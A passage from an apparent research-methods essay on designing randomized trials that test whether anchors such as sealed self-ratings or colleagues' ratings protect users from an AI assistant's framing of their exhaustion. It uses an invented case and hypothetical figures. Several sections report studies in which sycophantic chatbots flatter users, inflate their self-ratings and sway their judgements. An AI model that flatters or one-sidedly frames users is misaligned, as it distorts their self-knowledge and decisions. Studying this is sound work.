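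The Harvard guide suggests five to seven vignettes for very diverse populations and fewer within a single culture, spread evenly over the range where people place themselves. It also advises asking for the self-rating first, because vignettes could influence it. A year later, in *Improving Anchoring Vignettes*, Hopkins and King (2010) reported experiments in which putting the vignettes first led people to use the scale in a common way, and argued that this influence is helpful. In a trial of anchors, researchers who want to find out whether a framing has shifted the scale should put the self-rating first. Those who want to help users resist such a shift can show the vignettes first, but the vignettes are then part of the safeguard, so only the groups with an anchor should see them before rating themselves.

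### Why the comparison measure must be a different record

Suppose the anchor is a rating of Ruth's competence by her deputy, who gives her a 4 when she is really a 6. Ruth trusts the rating and gives herself a 4 too. If the researchers compare her answer with the deputy's rating, they find no gap and conclude that the anchor has made her accurate. They would find that it has pulled her answer two points too low if they instead used a ledger test whose result she has never seen.

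Vazire and Mehl describe the same problem in research on self-knowledge. Studies that tested people's predictions about themselves against their own later reports found that people knew themselves best, but this comparison favours self-predictions. Vazire and Mehl instead used a criterion that came from neither the person nor her friends. In a trial of anchors, the comparison measure has to be independent of both the self-report and the anchor.

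An anchor and a comparison measure of the same kind may not be independent enough. If they are ratings from two colleagues, both may reflect the same office gossip. It is better to pair a colleague's rating with a test, or a sealed self-rating with colleagues' ratings. There are good candidates for both the anchor and the comparison measure for competence, but not for exhaustion, because Ruth is probably the best judge of her own exhaustion and outside records capture only parts of it. A trial can therefore support a firmer claim about competence.

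### When the assistant holds the record

The assistant can influence an anchor most directly by storing it and reporting it back to the user. Experiments on symptom ratings show how much influence this would give it. Merckelbach, Jelicic and Pieters (2011), in *Misinformation increases symptom reporting*, had 78 students rate their psychological symptoms, then falsely told them they had rated two of the symptoms relatively highly. In the interview that followed, 63% did not notice the discrepancy. A week later, these participants reported more of the two symptoms than they had at first.

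Participants who accept altered ratings might be too polite to contradict a researcher. Van Helvoort, Otgaar and Merckelbach (2020), in *Worsening of Self-Reported Symptoms Through Suggestive Feedback*, tried to remove that pressure. Eighty students rated how often they experienced 39 symptoms, from 0 (never) to 5 (very often). A sham computer program then showed them six of their ratings, chosen at random, with two of the six raised by two points. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Misleading Feedback Could Make Psychological Symptoms Worse*, the researchers presented the program as an unfinished algorithm, encouraged complaints and reacted with appreciation when somebody disputed a score. About two thirds of participants still accepted both false ratings, and 71% of those wrote explanations that fitted the inflated numbers. When they filled in the checklist again,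 their ratings rose sharply for the two altered symptoms and only moderately for the unaltered ones.

The comparison between altered and unaltered symptoms is the strongest evidence, because the symptoms to alter were chosen at random. The comparison between people who accepted the false scores and people who rejected them is weaker, because the two groups may already have differed.

The direction of the error matters too. Merckelbach, Dalsklev and colleagues (2017), in *Symptom Self-Reports Are Susceptible to Misinformation*, raised one of each student's ratings and lowered another. About 82% accepted the raised rating and 67% the lowered one, and only the raised ones clearly carried over to a test some days later. In a second experiment, they didn't alter any ratings but told students, falsely, that a slight majority of their peers regularly had certain symptoms. On the second test, students'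 ratings fell for the other symptoms but not for these. What the students were told is uncomfortably similar to an assistant's remark that many people would call Ruth's month burnout.

All of these researchers gave people false information, so their experiments don't show what an accurate but slanted summary would do, such as an assistant describing Ruth's sealed 4 as "you were already getting tired in January." But they do show that people's memory of their own ratings is a poor defence against false reports from whoever holds the record. (The next section describes experiments with false readings from sleep devices, which raise a similar worry about sensors.) *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* offers some reassurance, because most of its participants could still reproduce their original ratings of sympathy after seeing altered ones, including participants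 who had missed the alteration. So it is worth asking Ruth to write down what she remembers of her sealed rating before she opens it. If her memory and the record disagree, the researchers can check their own copy.

### Drafts, friends and messages

An assistant can also influence an anchor while the user is making it. Ruth might ask it to help her word her January baseline, and she would probably be happy with the result. The best evidence for this comes from *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), in which 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about political issues with and without AI help. In the main study, writers could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time, usually slightly. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, and in about half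 of those cases they said it expressed their opinion better. So a user's approval of a baseline doesn't prove that the wording is hers.

The study mainly measured how such text changes a reader's impression of the writer. A separate group of 11,091 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. On scales from 0 to 100, the same writers seemed 7.8 points more confident, 9.6 points more optimistic and 4.5 points friendlier with AI help than in their own words. They also seemed less angry. Three AI models produced much the same pattern. Warning writers about these effects did not lead them to edit more.

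For a trial of anchors, the more worrying result is that AI help made writers seem more alike. Writers whose own paragraphs had seemed unconfident gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, while those whose paragraphs had seemed confident gained only 2.6. If the same happens in private messages, a friend who knows Ruth mainly through texts that an assistant polished will misjudge her most during a bad month. But the readers were strangers judging a single political paragraph, and a friend of ten years has much more to go on. The study also compared two impressions of each writer and did not measure how confident the writer really was. The result is a good reason to recruit people who see the user in person, but it does not show that friends' ratings are useless.

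Friends can pick up the framing without reading any AI text. If Ruth has spent March answering questions about what drained her, she will talk about those things at lunch, which puts her companion in much the same position as the listeners in the experiment by Swann and colleagues. A friend may also use the same assistant and ask it whether Ruth seems burned out. Sensors are safer, but their records can still be influenced. Lam and colleagues' staff used each person's sleep diary to help decide when the watch data showed sleep beginning and ending, so anything that changed what people wrote in the diary could have slightly changed the "objective" record.

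If contamination reaches the anchor, the user consults a second source that repeats the assistant's framing, so the anchor protects her less. Contamination of the comparison measure leads researchers to underestimate how much the assistant distorts users' self-assessments. In the invented trial above, the framing effect without an anchor was 1.2 points. Suppose colleagues' ratings of exhaustion also differ by 0.4 points between the two groups, only because "burnout" users talk about burnout at work. Researchers who trust those ratings will conclude that the framing made people 0.4 points more exhausted and distorted their self-reports by only 0.8 points.

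Comparing two framings also cannot reveal influence that both groups share. If assistants make users' messages sound cheerful in both groups, friends will overrate everyone's mood equally, and the groups will not differ.

### Checking an anchor before the trial

Researchers can rule out the worst anchors cheaply, before any user meets a framing.

1. Write down who produces the record, where it is stored, who can edit it and in what form the user will see it. Reject any record that the assistant helps to draft, can open or will summarise. This includes files and inboxes to which users have given it access.
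2. Measure the record's reliability, by repeating it within a week or two or by comparing independent raters.
3. Measure how closely it agrees with self-reports among people who have not been using the assistant. This gives the ordinary gap, which for sleep may be large.
4. Ask each friend or colleague how much of their contact with the user is in person, whether they use the same assistant and whether the user has told them what it says about her. Replace those who know her mainly through messages.
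5. Run a pilot in which users meet the two framings at random for a few weeks, and compare both the anchor and the comparison measure between the groups.

The pilot's result is easy to interpret for a rating that users sealed before the random assignment. The two groups' sealed ratings can differ only by chance, and each one should match the researchers' copy exactly. If one doesn't, somebody or something has altered it.

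A record that researchers collect during the pilot is harder to judge, because the framing may really have changed the users' state. If sleep logs, error counts and ratings by colleagues who rarely talk to the user all shift in the same direction, a real change is the most likely explanation. If only the ratings by the user's lunch companions shift, contamination is more likely.

Researchers can also test a suspected route directly by borrowing Röttger and colleagues' design. They ask each user for two messages about the same week, one written with the assistant's help and one without, and show each to different raters. Because both messages describe the same week, any consistent difference in the ratings comes from the text.

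A small pilot can reveal serious contamination but cannot prove that a measure is free of it. With n users in each group, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 1.96 × √(2/n) standard deviations, which is 0.39 with 50 users per group and 0.20 with 200. If colleagues' ratings differ by 0.3 standard deviations in a pilot with 50 users per group, the plausible range runs from about −0.1 to 0.7. The difference could be due to chance, or it could be larger than the framing effect the trial is designed to detect. The researchers should find colleagues who hear less from the user, or repeat the pilot with more people, before relying on those ratings.

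## Varying the assistant's framing at random

Researchers can only tell whether an anchor works if there is some influence for it to counteract. They have to create that influence by giving some users one framing and others the opposite, while keeping everything else the same between the groups. Psychologists ran similar experiments with sleep trackers long before chatbots were common.

### False news about last night's sleep

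The best model is a trial by Gavriloff and colleagues, *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (2018). Actigraphy estimates sleep from wrist movements. The 63 participants all had insomnia, and each wore a watch that combined a movement sensor with a diary. At the time they usually got up, the watch gave them sham feedback on how well they had slept. The researchers had randomly assigned each participant to be told that the night had gone well or badly.

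Participants rated their symptoms just before the news arrived, at noon, at three o'clock, and again in a laboratory that evening. By the evening, the group given bad news reported less alertness (d = 0.79) and more sleepiness and fatigue (d = 0.55) than the group given good news. Everyone also took a computerised vigilance test, on which the groups differed by only d = 0.12, which could easily be chance.

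A trial of framings can copy most of this design. The ratings from before the news showed whether the groups started out alike. The watch, timing and questions were the same for everyone, so only the news differed. The vigilance test provided a comparison measure that didn't depend on what participants thought of their own alertness.

The trial is too small to show that the news changed only what people reported and not their actual alertness. With about 32 people in each group, the 95% margin of error is about 0.5 standard deviations, so the true difference in vigilance could be as large as 0.6. The vigilance test also measures only part of what people mean by feeling alert. And the watch gave people false information, which is a stronger intervention than framing.

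### People who do not believe what they hear

Semler and Harvey (2005), in *Misperception of sleep can adversely affect daytime functioning in insomnia*, had already given the same people both good and bad feedback about their sleep. Their 22 participants, students and staff at a university, slept with a movement sensor on the wrist and a box by the bed. Each morning for three days, the box showed a sleep score that supposedly came from the sensor. The box was actually a disguised pager, and the score was either 1 ("poor") or 4 ("good"), in an order fixed beforehand. Semler and Harvey didn't use the top score of 5 because people in a pilot study had not found it believable.

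After bad scores, participants rated their negative thoughts about sleep at about 4.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.3 after good scores. They also reported feeling sleepier after bad scores, although the sensor had recorded nearly the same amount of sleep before both kinds of score (7.2 and 7.3 hours).

Comparing people with themselves removes differences between people, which is how such a small study could detect an effect. But this design would not suit a trial that lasts months. A new sleep score replaces yesterday's, but if the assistant switched from "burnout" to "a busy spell" after a month, the earlier talk of burnout would remain in Ruth's memory and in the assistant's stored notes. Each user should therefore keep one framing throughout.

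At the end, Semler and Harvey asked participants whether they had believed the scores. Six had doubted them on at least one morning, and the analysis left them out, so the results describe the effect only on people who believed the scores. If the scores had no effect on the six doubters, the difference of 1.2 points in negative thoughts would shrink to 1.2 × 22/28, or a little over 0.9, for all 28 people. Asking at the end is also a problem, because some people may have stopped believing the scores after a bad one didn't match how they felt. The exclusion would then have removed the very people whom the scores had failed to influence.

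Exclusions would do more damage in a trial with separate groups. Suppose rested users dismiss "burnout" and exhausted users dismiss "a busy spell". If the researchers drop everyone who dismissed the framing they were given, the "burnout" group will consist mostly of exhausted people and the "busy spell" group mostly of rested ones. A framing effect would then appear even if the assistant had changed no ratings. The main analysis should therefore include every user in her randomly assigned group, and the researchers can report separately on who found the assistant credible.

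Semler and Harvey also deliberately did not ask participants to write down how well they thought they had slept, because they wanted the scores to be believable. In other words, they expected people with their own estimate in front of them to be harder to fool. A sealed self-rating is meant to have this effect, but their experiment didn't test whether it does.

### One signal under different labels

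The experiment in *On Being Told How We Feel* (Hollis et al., 2018) comes closer to framing as defined here. It used electrodermal activity, the changes in the skin's electrical conductance that accompany sweating. These changes indicate arousal, which can come from excitement or dread. The 64 participants saw such data presented as a sign of being "alert and engaged", as a sign of being "stressed", or with no label.

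Participants' beliefs about their own emotions followed the label. Some deferred to the system over their own judgement because they believed it had access to hidden information about them, even though they described strategies for testing whether it was right.

Ruth's case closely parallels this one, because nine late evenings can also fit more than one description. But Ruth knows what her evenings were like, so she may be harder to sway than someone looking at a graph of skin conductance, which most people don't know how to interpret. The experiment was also small and concerned momentary feelings, so it is better evidence that labels can matter than of how much they would matter over months.

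### Writing two framings of the same month

A good way to build framings is to write the shared part first. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, did this with videos of less than five minutes that presented AI language models as machines, tools or companions. All three videos had the same introduction, conclusion, narrator and explanation of how the models learn, and each had one section of its own. Each of the 470 participants watched one video or none, and those who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to the models than any other group did.

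A conversation is harder to control than a video, because the assistant has to respond to whatever the user says. One solution is to split the work between two models. After each of Ruth's messages, the first model lists the facts in it without comment. The second writes the reply from that list, following one of two sets of standing instructions. Both sets require it to mention every important fact, give the same practical advice and keep to the same length. The sets differ in which facts the assistant returns to, what it asks about next and how it describes the situation as a whole.

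In Ruth's case, the "burnout" version would still mention the clean books, and the "busy spell" version would still mention the missed deadline. Any notes the assistant stores should follow the same rules.

Both versions must mention every fact because a selection of true facts can mislead as effectively as false statements. Batista and Griffiths (2026) demonstrated this with a guessing game in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, a paper on the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter their users too much. They showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked for the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guessed "increases by two" might then see 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. After two such examples, people's confidence in their guesses had risen by an average of 9.5 points out of 100. Among people who saw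 random sets of even numbers, confidence fell by 56.8 points, and 29.5% of them found the rule, compared with 8.4% of those who saw only confirming examples.

Batista and Griffiths also showed mathematically that this can happen to a perfectly rational person who doesn't know how the examples were chosen. Suppose 60% of Ruth's evenings would be draining if she were burned out, and 40% if she were merely busy. One draining evening, picked at random, should multiply the odds of burnout by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If she starts at even odds, five such evenings should multiply them by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which raises the probability of burnout to 88%. But an assistant that is looking for draining evenings can find five in either case, so its list should not change her estimate. If she treats the list as a random sample, she will still raise her estimate to 88%.

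Emphasizing some facts has an effect similar to leaving others out, though milder, so researchers can't completely separate framing from selection. They can at least leave out the same facts in every framing. If they also want to know the effect of omitting facts, they should test it in a separate group.

The advice should also be the same under each framing. An assistant that talks about burnout will naturally suggest rest, and if only the "burnout" users are told to take Friday off, a later difference in exhaustion may come from the day off. Some researchers may want to test framing and advice together, because real assistants offer both, but they could not then attribute the result to wording and emphasis.

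### Checking what the assistant actually said

Instructing an assistant to use a particular framing doesn't guarantee that it will, so researchers have to read the conversations. For example, in an experiment on how chatbots influence choices, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*) listed 201 considerations for and against the options participants faced. A language model then marked which of these the chatbot had raised in each of about 10,000 conversations, and rated how agreeable and flattering it had been. Human assistants rated a random subset, and their ratings correlated strongly with the model's.

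In any trial of conversations, what a chatbot says depends on what the user has said, which depends in turn on what the chatbot said earlier. If "burnout" users start to bring up more bad evenings, the transcripts will contain more bad evenings, even if the assistant followed its instructions perfectly. So Conlon and Schwardmann also sent each version of the chatbot the same 60 opening messages and compared the first replies. A trial of framings should check both the replies to fixed messages, which show whether the two versions treat the same input as intended, and the full transcripts, which show what users experienced.

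Here is what a successful check might look like for the invented trial:

| In the assistant's replies | "Burnout" | "A busy spell" | Meant to differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important facts mentioned at least once | 94% | 93% | No |
| Replies with a false statement about the user | 0.5% | 0.4% | No |
| Replies that suggest rest | 11% | 10% | No |
| Average length in words | 118 | 121 | No |
| Replies that return to a setback | 61% | 22% | Yes |
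| Replies that return to a success | 20% | 63% | Yes |

The people who count these things should work from transcripts without knowing what the study predicts. Researchers also need to fix in advance how large a difference they will tolerate in the first four rows, because a difference that could be due to chance may still be real. That limit has to be small enough to rule out differences that matter. Batista and Griffiths, for instance, described two versions of their chatbot as equivalent because the rates at which people found the rule were within 11.9 percentage points of each other. Those rates were only 5.9% and 8.4%, so even a version with which nobody found the rule would have differed from either by less than the limit.

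Users' impressions of the assistant are also worth collecting. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes checking each version of a chatbot by counting behaviours in its replies and by asking participants how it came across. If users in the "busy spell" group find their assistant much kinder or cleverer, they may talk to it more, and the two groups would then differ in the amount of conversation as well as the framing.

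### Why a trial needs both a neutral assistant and no assistant

Comparing two opposite framings can show that framing matters, but not which one is responsible for the effect. Semler and Harvey recognised this and called for a repeat of their study with a group that received no score. The three invented sets of average exhaustion ratings below all have a framing effect of 1.2 points.

| | "Burnout" | Neutral assistant | "A busy spell" | No assistant |
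|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 6.4 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Second set | 6.4 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Third set | 6.4 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 5.0 |

In the first set, talk of burnout raises people's exhaustion ratings, while the gentler framing has almost no effect. In the second, talk of burnout doesn't distort the ratings, but "a busy spell" lowers them. In the third, the two framings shift ratings by equal amounts in opposite directions, and talking to even a neutral assistant every evening raises them by 0.8 points, an effect that would go unnoticed without the last column.

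A neutral assistant is hard to build, and a model's default settings don't provide one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on a set of questions in which users first state their own view. The model agreed with the user 71.7% of the time with no special instructions, 54.8% when instructed to judge claims on their merits, and 89.5% when instructed to be strongly sycophantic. Users in the study also found the more objective version less respectful and less satisfying, so a neutral assistant may lose some users.

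Replies that look neutral to researchers may not look neutral to users. Stanford researchers studying advice about personal quarrels left a neutral group out of their experiments (described in the next part) because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. For Ruth's trial, the assistant could reasonably restate the facts in the order she gave them, without giving the month a label. People who don't know the purpose of the study can then read samples and judge whether they sound closer to "burnout" or to "a busy spell". If most choose the same one, the neutral version needs rewriting.

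Researchers also need to decide what the no-assistant group should do with the time that others spend talking to the assistant. Ruth recalls her whole day to tell the assistant about it, and recalling it might change her rating even if she got no reply. The no-assistant group could write the same kind of account in a diary each evening. If there is enough money for another group that does nothing, comparing the two would show how recalling the day affects ratings.

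### What sycophantic chatbots do to self-ratings

Several large experiments have randomly varied a chatbot's attitude towards its users. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) reported three, with 3,285 people in total, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Participants had short conversations about political topics such as gun control. Sycophantic chatbots, which validated participants' views, made those views more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Most importantly for self-assessment, people who spoke to the sycophantic chatbots came to rate themselves further above average on desirable traits, including intelligence and empathy, though the conversations were about politics. Participants also regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased.

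*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a first experiment in which people talked to a sycophantic chatbot, a disagreeable one, one without special instructions, or one that talked about owning cats and dogs. The last group controls for the time people spend chatting. The third experiment separated facts from validation by having some chatbots supply facts and others merely agree or disagree. One-sided facts were the main reason political attitudes shifted, while validation was the reason people enjoyed the conversation. Because that analysis concerned politics, it doesn't show whether facts or validation inflated the self-ratings.

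The Stanford experiments measured self-assessment more directly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 2,405 people to rate from 1 to 7 how right they had been in a quarrel. In two of the three experiments, participants imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their conduct. Approval raised their ratings by 2.04 points in one experiment and 1.53 in the other. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those with the approving chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points higher and were less willing to apologise or make amends.

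A difference of a whole point after one conversation is large, but the study compared two extremes. According to the instructions, which appear in an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as the reverse. Without a neutral group, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the first chatbot's flattery and how much from the second's scolding.

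The disapproving chatbot also mentioned the other person in the quarrel more often than the approving one, which suggested considering other people's perspectives in fewer than 10% of its replies. If this prompts a user to think about the quarrel from her sister's side, she has received more than a different framing of the same facts. A transcript check should catch this kind of imbalance before a trial begins.

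One of the experiments with imagined quarrels came closer to isolating tone. The researchers had a model rewrite each reply to make the same points the way a close friend would. The warmer style had no detectable effect on how right people thought they were.

### When information outweighs framing

Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot, which is somewhat sycophantic, moved people away from the view they were already leaning toward. Of the 249 experts they surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that it would push people further toward that view, as the results above might suggest.

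About 1,500 people each made ten decisions out of a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, how much to give to a stranger and how to forecast a company's earnings. Before each decision, they said which way they were leaning. They then made the decision straight away, after about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after the same time with one that had instructions to make them feel confident about their leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned one way and people who had leaned the other:

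| | Arguments that favoured the user's leaning | Gap between the two sides, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot flattered users and took their side more often than not. Yet it brought the two sides closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, probably because it also told users things they had not considered. Users' errors became smaller on tasks with a right answer.

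The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap 0.18 wider than the ordinary one did, which removed nearly all of the benefit. Talking to the sycophantic chatbot therefore moved people away from their initial leanings compared with using no chatbot, but towards those leanings compared with talking to the ordinary one. The comparison with no chatbot measures the effects of information and framing together, while the comparison between the two chatbots comes closer to measuring framing alone.

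Ruth may still have reason to worry, because none of the 30 decisions asked people to assess themselves, and the conversations were short. A chatbot can have more information than its user about tax or probability, but all it has about Ruth's exhaustion is what she has told it, so it has much less to offset the effect of its framing.

In the experiment, the share of arguments on the user's side predicted the chatbot's effect better than its agreement or flattery did. This fits what Rathje and colleagues found about one-sided facts and what Cheng and colleagues found about tone. If the chatbot influences users mainly through its choice of content, a trial that holds the facts equal may remove the strongest source of influence, and the remaining framing effect may be too small for any anchor to reduce measurably. The skin-conductance experiment suggests otherwise, because a label alone was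 enough to produce an effect. A pilot can show whether the framing effect is large enough for a trial of anchors. If it is negligible, the researchers should test a group that receives selective facts and describe the result as the effect of selection.

### Answers that suit the researchers

A participant who hears about burnout every evening and then gets a form about exhaustion may guess what the study is about. She may give a higher score to be helpful, or a lower one to show that she can't be led. Psychologists call such responses demand effects.

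Demand effects, which come from a wish to please the researchers, are easy to confuse with the effects of expectation. A person who expects to be tired may pay more attention to every yawn and honestly conclude that she is exhausted. The sleep experiments suggest that expectations can matter more than actual sleep. In Semler and Harvey's data, people who had slept over six and a half hours but received a bad score rated their sleepiness at 4.1 out of 7 on average, while those who had slept less but received a good score averaged 3.2. The second average comes from only eight nights, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. A trial should exclude demand effects but count expectations that the assistant creates, because they are part of the influence that an anchor is supposed to resist.

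Some outcomes are less open to this wish than ratings are. A participant can easily do worse on a vigilance test on purpose, but she can't do better than her reactions allow. Cheng and colleagues also analysed the messages that participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had received disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Participants could slant these messages too, but they are less likely to expect researchers to measure them.

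Asking people afterwards what they thought the study was about is useful, but dropping everyone who guessed correctly creates the same problem as dropping the disbelievers. In 2018, De Quidt and colleagues proposed a better method, in which researchers deliberately create demand and measure how far answers move. Just before the form appears, the researchers tell some randomly chosen users that they expect high ratings and tell others that they expect low ones. If these hints influence ratings at least as much as users' own guesses would, the average rating users would give without considering the researchers' expectations should lie between the two groups' averages.

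Suppose "burnout" users average 6.6 after the hint towards high ratings and 6.1 after the hint towards low ones, and "busy spell" users average 5.4 and 5.0. The smallest framing effect that fits these figures is 6.1 − 5.4 = 0.7 points, and the largest is 6.6 − 5.0 = 1.6. Demand could therefore explain part of the original estimate of 1.2, but not all of it. If the lower limit had been below zero, the researchers could not have ruled out that users were just giving the ratings they thought the researchers wanted.

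The hints reveal the purpose of the study to anyone who receives them, so in a trial that lasts months, they are best saved for a final form or used on a separate set of users.

### Consent, debriefing and limits

The sleep experiments depended on deceiving participants about their own sleep. Semler and Harvey obtained consent for the sensor, the scores and the diaries, but participants learned only afterwards that the scores were false. The ethics committee required the researchers to exclude anyone with current depression. At the end, the researchers explained the real purpose and checked that nobody had come to harm. Cheng and colleagues steered participants towards fairly minor quarrels, and told them afterwards that the experiment had assigned the chatbot's stance and that it was not a judgement of them.

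This seems defensible for a deception that lasts three days. It would be much harder to justify over several months, because people act on what they believe about themselves. Ruth might see a doctor, turn down a promotion or leave her job. An explanation at the end could not undo any of that, and it might not fully undo the belief either. In the classroom experiment on ADHD, most of the rise in people's belief that they had the disorder remained a week later.

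A trial of framings needs no false statements, since both versions of the assistant are accurate. The consent form can truthfully say that the study compares different ways of talking about a user's life, that chance will decide which one she gets, and that her assistant may dwell on some things more than others. Reading this could put people on their guard and hide the effect of the framing. The experiment with warning banners suggests that the effect of the disclosure would be small, because a warning about the chatbot's bias made little difference to its influence. Everyone reads the same form, so the form alone can't create a difference between the groups.

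Accurate framing can still do harm, and both versions carry risks. Months of talk about burnout could make someone feel worse. Months of "a busy spell" could persuade somebody who is really ill to put off getting help, which may be the greater danger because it looks so benign. Several limits follow from this:

- Neither version may suggest a diagnosis or discourage a user from seeing a doctor.
- If a user mentions self-harm or describes a medical emergency, the assistant drops its framing and directs her to help.
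- Someone outside the research team reviews ratings and sick leave during the trial, and can stop it if one group is doing clearly worse.
- Any user can leave at any time and learn at once which framing she had.

The debriefing should also be specific to each participant. For example, researchers can show Ruth the description of her March that she received next to the one that the other version of the assistant would have given. They should also delete the notes that the assistant stored about her during the trial. Otherwise, the next assistant that reads them will keep using the framing from the trial.

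## Comparing users with and without the anchor

A trial of anchors randomly assigns both the framing a user meets and whether she can see the anchor when she rates herself. One coin toss puts Ruth in the "burnout" or the "busy spell" group, and a second, independent toss decides whether her form includes the anchor. This produces four groups, called cells, of about equal size.

### What each cell contributes

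The difference between the two cells without an anchor measures how much the assistant influences users' self-assessments (1.2 points in the invented trial), and the difference between the two cells with an anchor measures how much of that influence remains (0.4 points).

Researchers should also compare users with and without the anchor who saw the same framing. The anchor lowered "burnout" ratings by 0.5 points, from 6.4 to 5.9, and raised "busy spell" ratings by 0.3, from 5.2 to 5.5. The average of the two changes, (−0.5 + 0.3) / 2 = −0.1, is the anchor's overall effect on ratings. The difference between them, 0.3 − (−0.5) = 0.8, is the protection effect.

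A trial can't measure the anchor's effect if every participant has the anchor. Suppose the framing effect is 0.4 points. The anchor may have reduced it from 1.2, or the effect may have been that small without it. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes an experiment in which everyone had something like an anchor. Participants judged a claim, read an AI system's response and judged the claim again on a slider that marked their first answer. The mark may have kept some people close to that answer, but there was no group without it for comparison. This didn't matter for that experiment, which was about the AI's level of detail and confidence.

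Researchers should collect the same records in all four cells and randomly choose which users see them. If only the users with an anchor had to ask a colleague for a rating, they might also talk to that colleague more about work. For users who are shown their records, the form can stay locked until they open them. *Borrowed or kept?* describes a similar lock, which hid an AI writing assistant until participants had submitted their own position and a short outline. Users who open the record and then ignore it still count as users with an anchor, because people would ignore it in real life too.

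Researchers can delay the second coin toss until the form opens. Up to that point, "burnout" users with and without an anchor will have been treated the same way, so their true exhaustion will be the same on average. As described earlier, part of a framing effect may be a real difference in exhaustion. With a late toss, that part is the same size with and without the anchor, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one framing effect from the other. The protection effect then measures only a change in how people rate themselves.

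A late toss tests only a single look at the anchor. Someone who sees her sealed rating every month might learn to use it, or might tell the assistant about it. A late toss therefore suits a first trial, which has to establish whether anchors can work at all, but a trial of the safeguard as people would use it has to show them the anchor from the start.

Users in the "no anchor" cells can still draw on friends, memories and perhaps a watch, and they can contradict the assistant. Swann (1987) argues in *Identity Negotiation* that laboratory studies exaggerate how easily people's views of themselves change, because participants usually can't answer back. In Swann and Hill's 1982 experiment, an accomplice told some people that they seemed submissive when they saw themselves as dominant, or the reverse. Those who could then interact with the accomplice changed their self-ratings little compared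 with those who couldn't. The protection effect is therefore what a formal anchor adds to people's ordinary defences. Researchers should ask users in every cell what they looked at before they filled in the form. If half of the "no anchor" users check their own sleep logs, the trial will underestimate the effect of a sleep log.

### A neutral assistant with the anchor

The average push of −0.1 comes from users who had heard one of two slanted descriptions. To measure the anchor's effect when there is no slant to correct, researchers need two more groups that talk to a neutral assistant, one with the anchor and one without. Suppose the neutral group without the anchor averages 5.8. If the group with it averages 5.7, the anchor barely changes undistorted ratings. If that group averages 5.0, the anchor is pulling ratings towards last summer's level, and some of its apparent protection may just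 be the anchoring effect.

Medical researchers began testing this kind of anchor long before AI assistants existed, by asking whether patients should see their previous answers when they repeat a questionnaire. In *Should study subjects see their previous responses?*, Guyatt, Berman and colleagues (1985) gave 43 people with stable heart or lung disease questionnaires both with and without their earlier answers, at three visits two weeks apart. Ratings of breathlessness, fatigue and emotional state varied substantially less when patients could see their earlier answers.

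Steadier ratings help clinical trials because researchers need fewer patients, but they don't establish that an anchor makes self-assessments more accurate. These patients' health had not changed much, so their steadier ratings may have been more accurate, or the patients may simply have copied their old answers. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only by testing people whose state has changed.

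### Users whose state really changes

A trial also needs some users whose exhaustion really changes, to see whether those with an anchor still report it.

Researchers can't ethically exhaust people, so the change should be an improvement. They could randomly choose half of the users who have a neutral assistant, give them a week of paid leave before the final form, and use the comparison measure to check that it helped. If the leave lowers exhaustion ratings by 1.0 point among users without an anchor, a drop of 0.9 among users with one would mean the anchor hid almost none of the improvement, while a drop of 0.2 would mean it kept their ratings tied to how they felt in the past.

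The medical studies are fairly reassuring about whether patients simply copy their earlier answers. Guyatt and colleagues also followed 13 patients with lung disease before and after doctors optimised their treatment. The patients reported similarly large improvements whether or not they could see their earlier answers. *Should study subjects see their previous responses: Data from a randomized control trial* (Guyatt, Townsend and colleagues, 1989) reports a stronger test from a drug trial. When patients saw their earlier answers, changes in their reported breathlessness and fatigue were more closely related to breathing tests and the distance they could walk in six minutes. Copying would have weakened that relationship, so the earlier answers seem to have helped patients judge how much they had changed.

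The advantage may not last for months. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial to Evaluate the Effect of Informing Patients*, Schünemann, Guyatt and colleagues (2002) randomly assigned 85 people to see or not see their earlier answers after a rehabilitation programme for lung disease, with about three months between questionnaires. Patients reported important improvements on most parts of both questionnaires, and seeing the earlier answers made little difference. So a sealed rating need not stop people from reporting improvement, but it may have little effect of any kind after three months.

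These patients had not been hearing an assistant's descriptions of them, so the studies can't show whether old answers protect against framing. The studies are also better evidence about improvement than about decline. An anchor that let Ruth report a good month but made her less likely to report a bad one would pass a test based on paid leave. Researchers can look for this problem without harming anyone by comparing users with and without an anchor whose sick leave or error counts rise during the trial, and checking whether each group reports more exhaustion. Decline isn't randomly assigned, so this comparison is weaker than the one based on paid leave.

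### A dummy anchor that takes the same time

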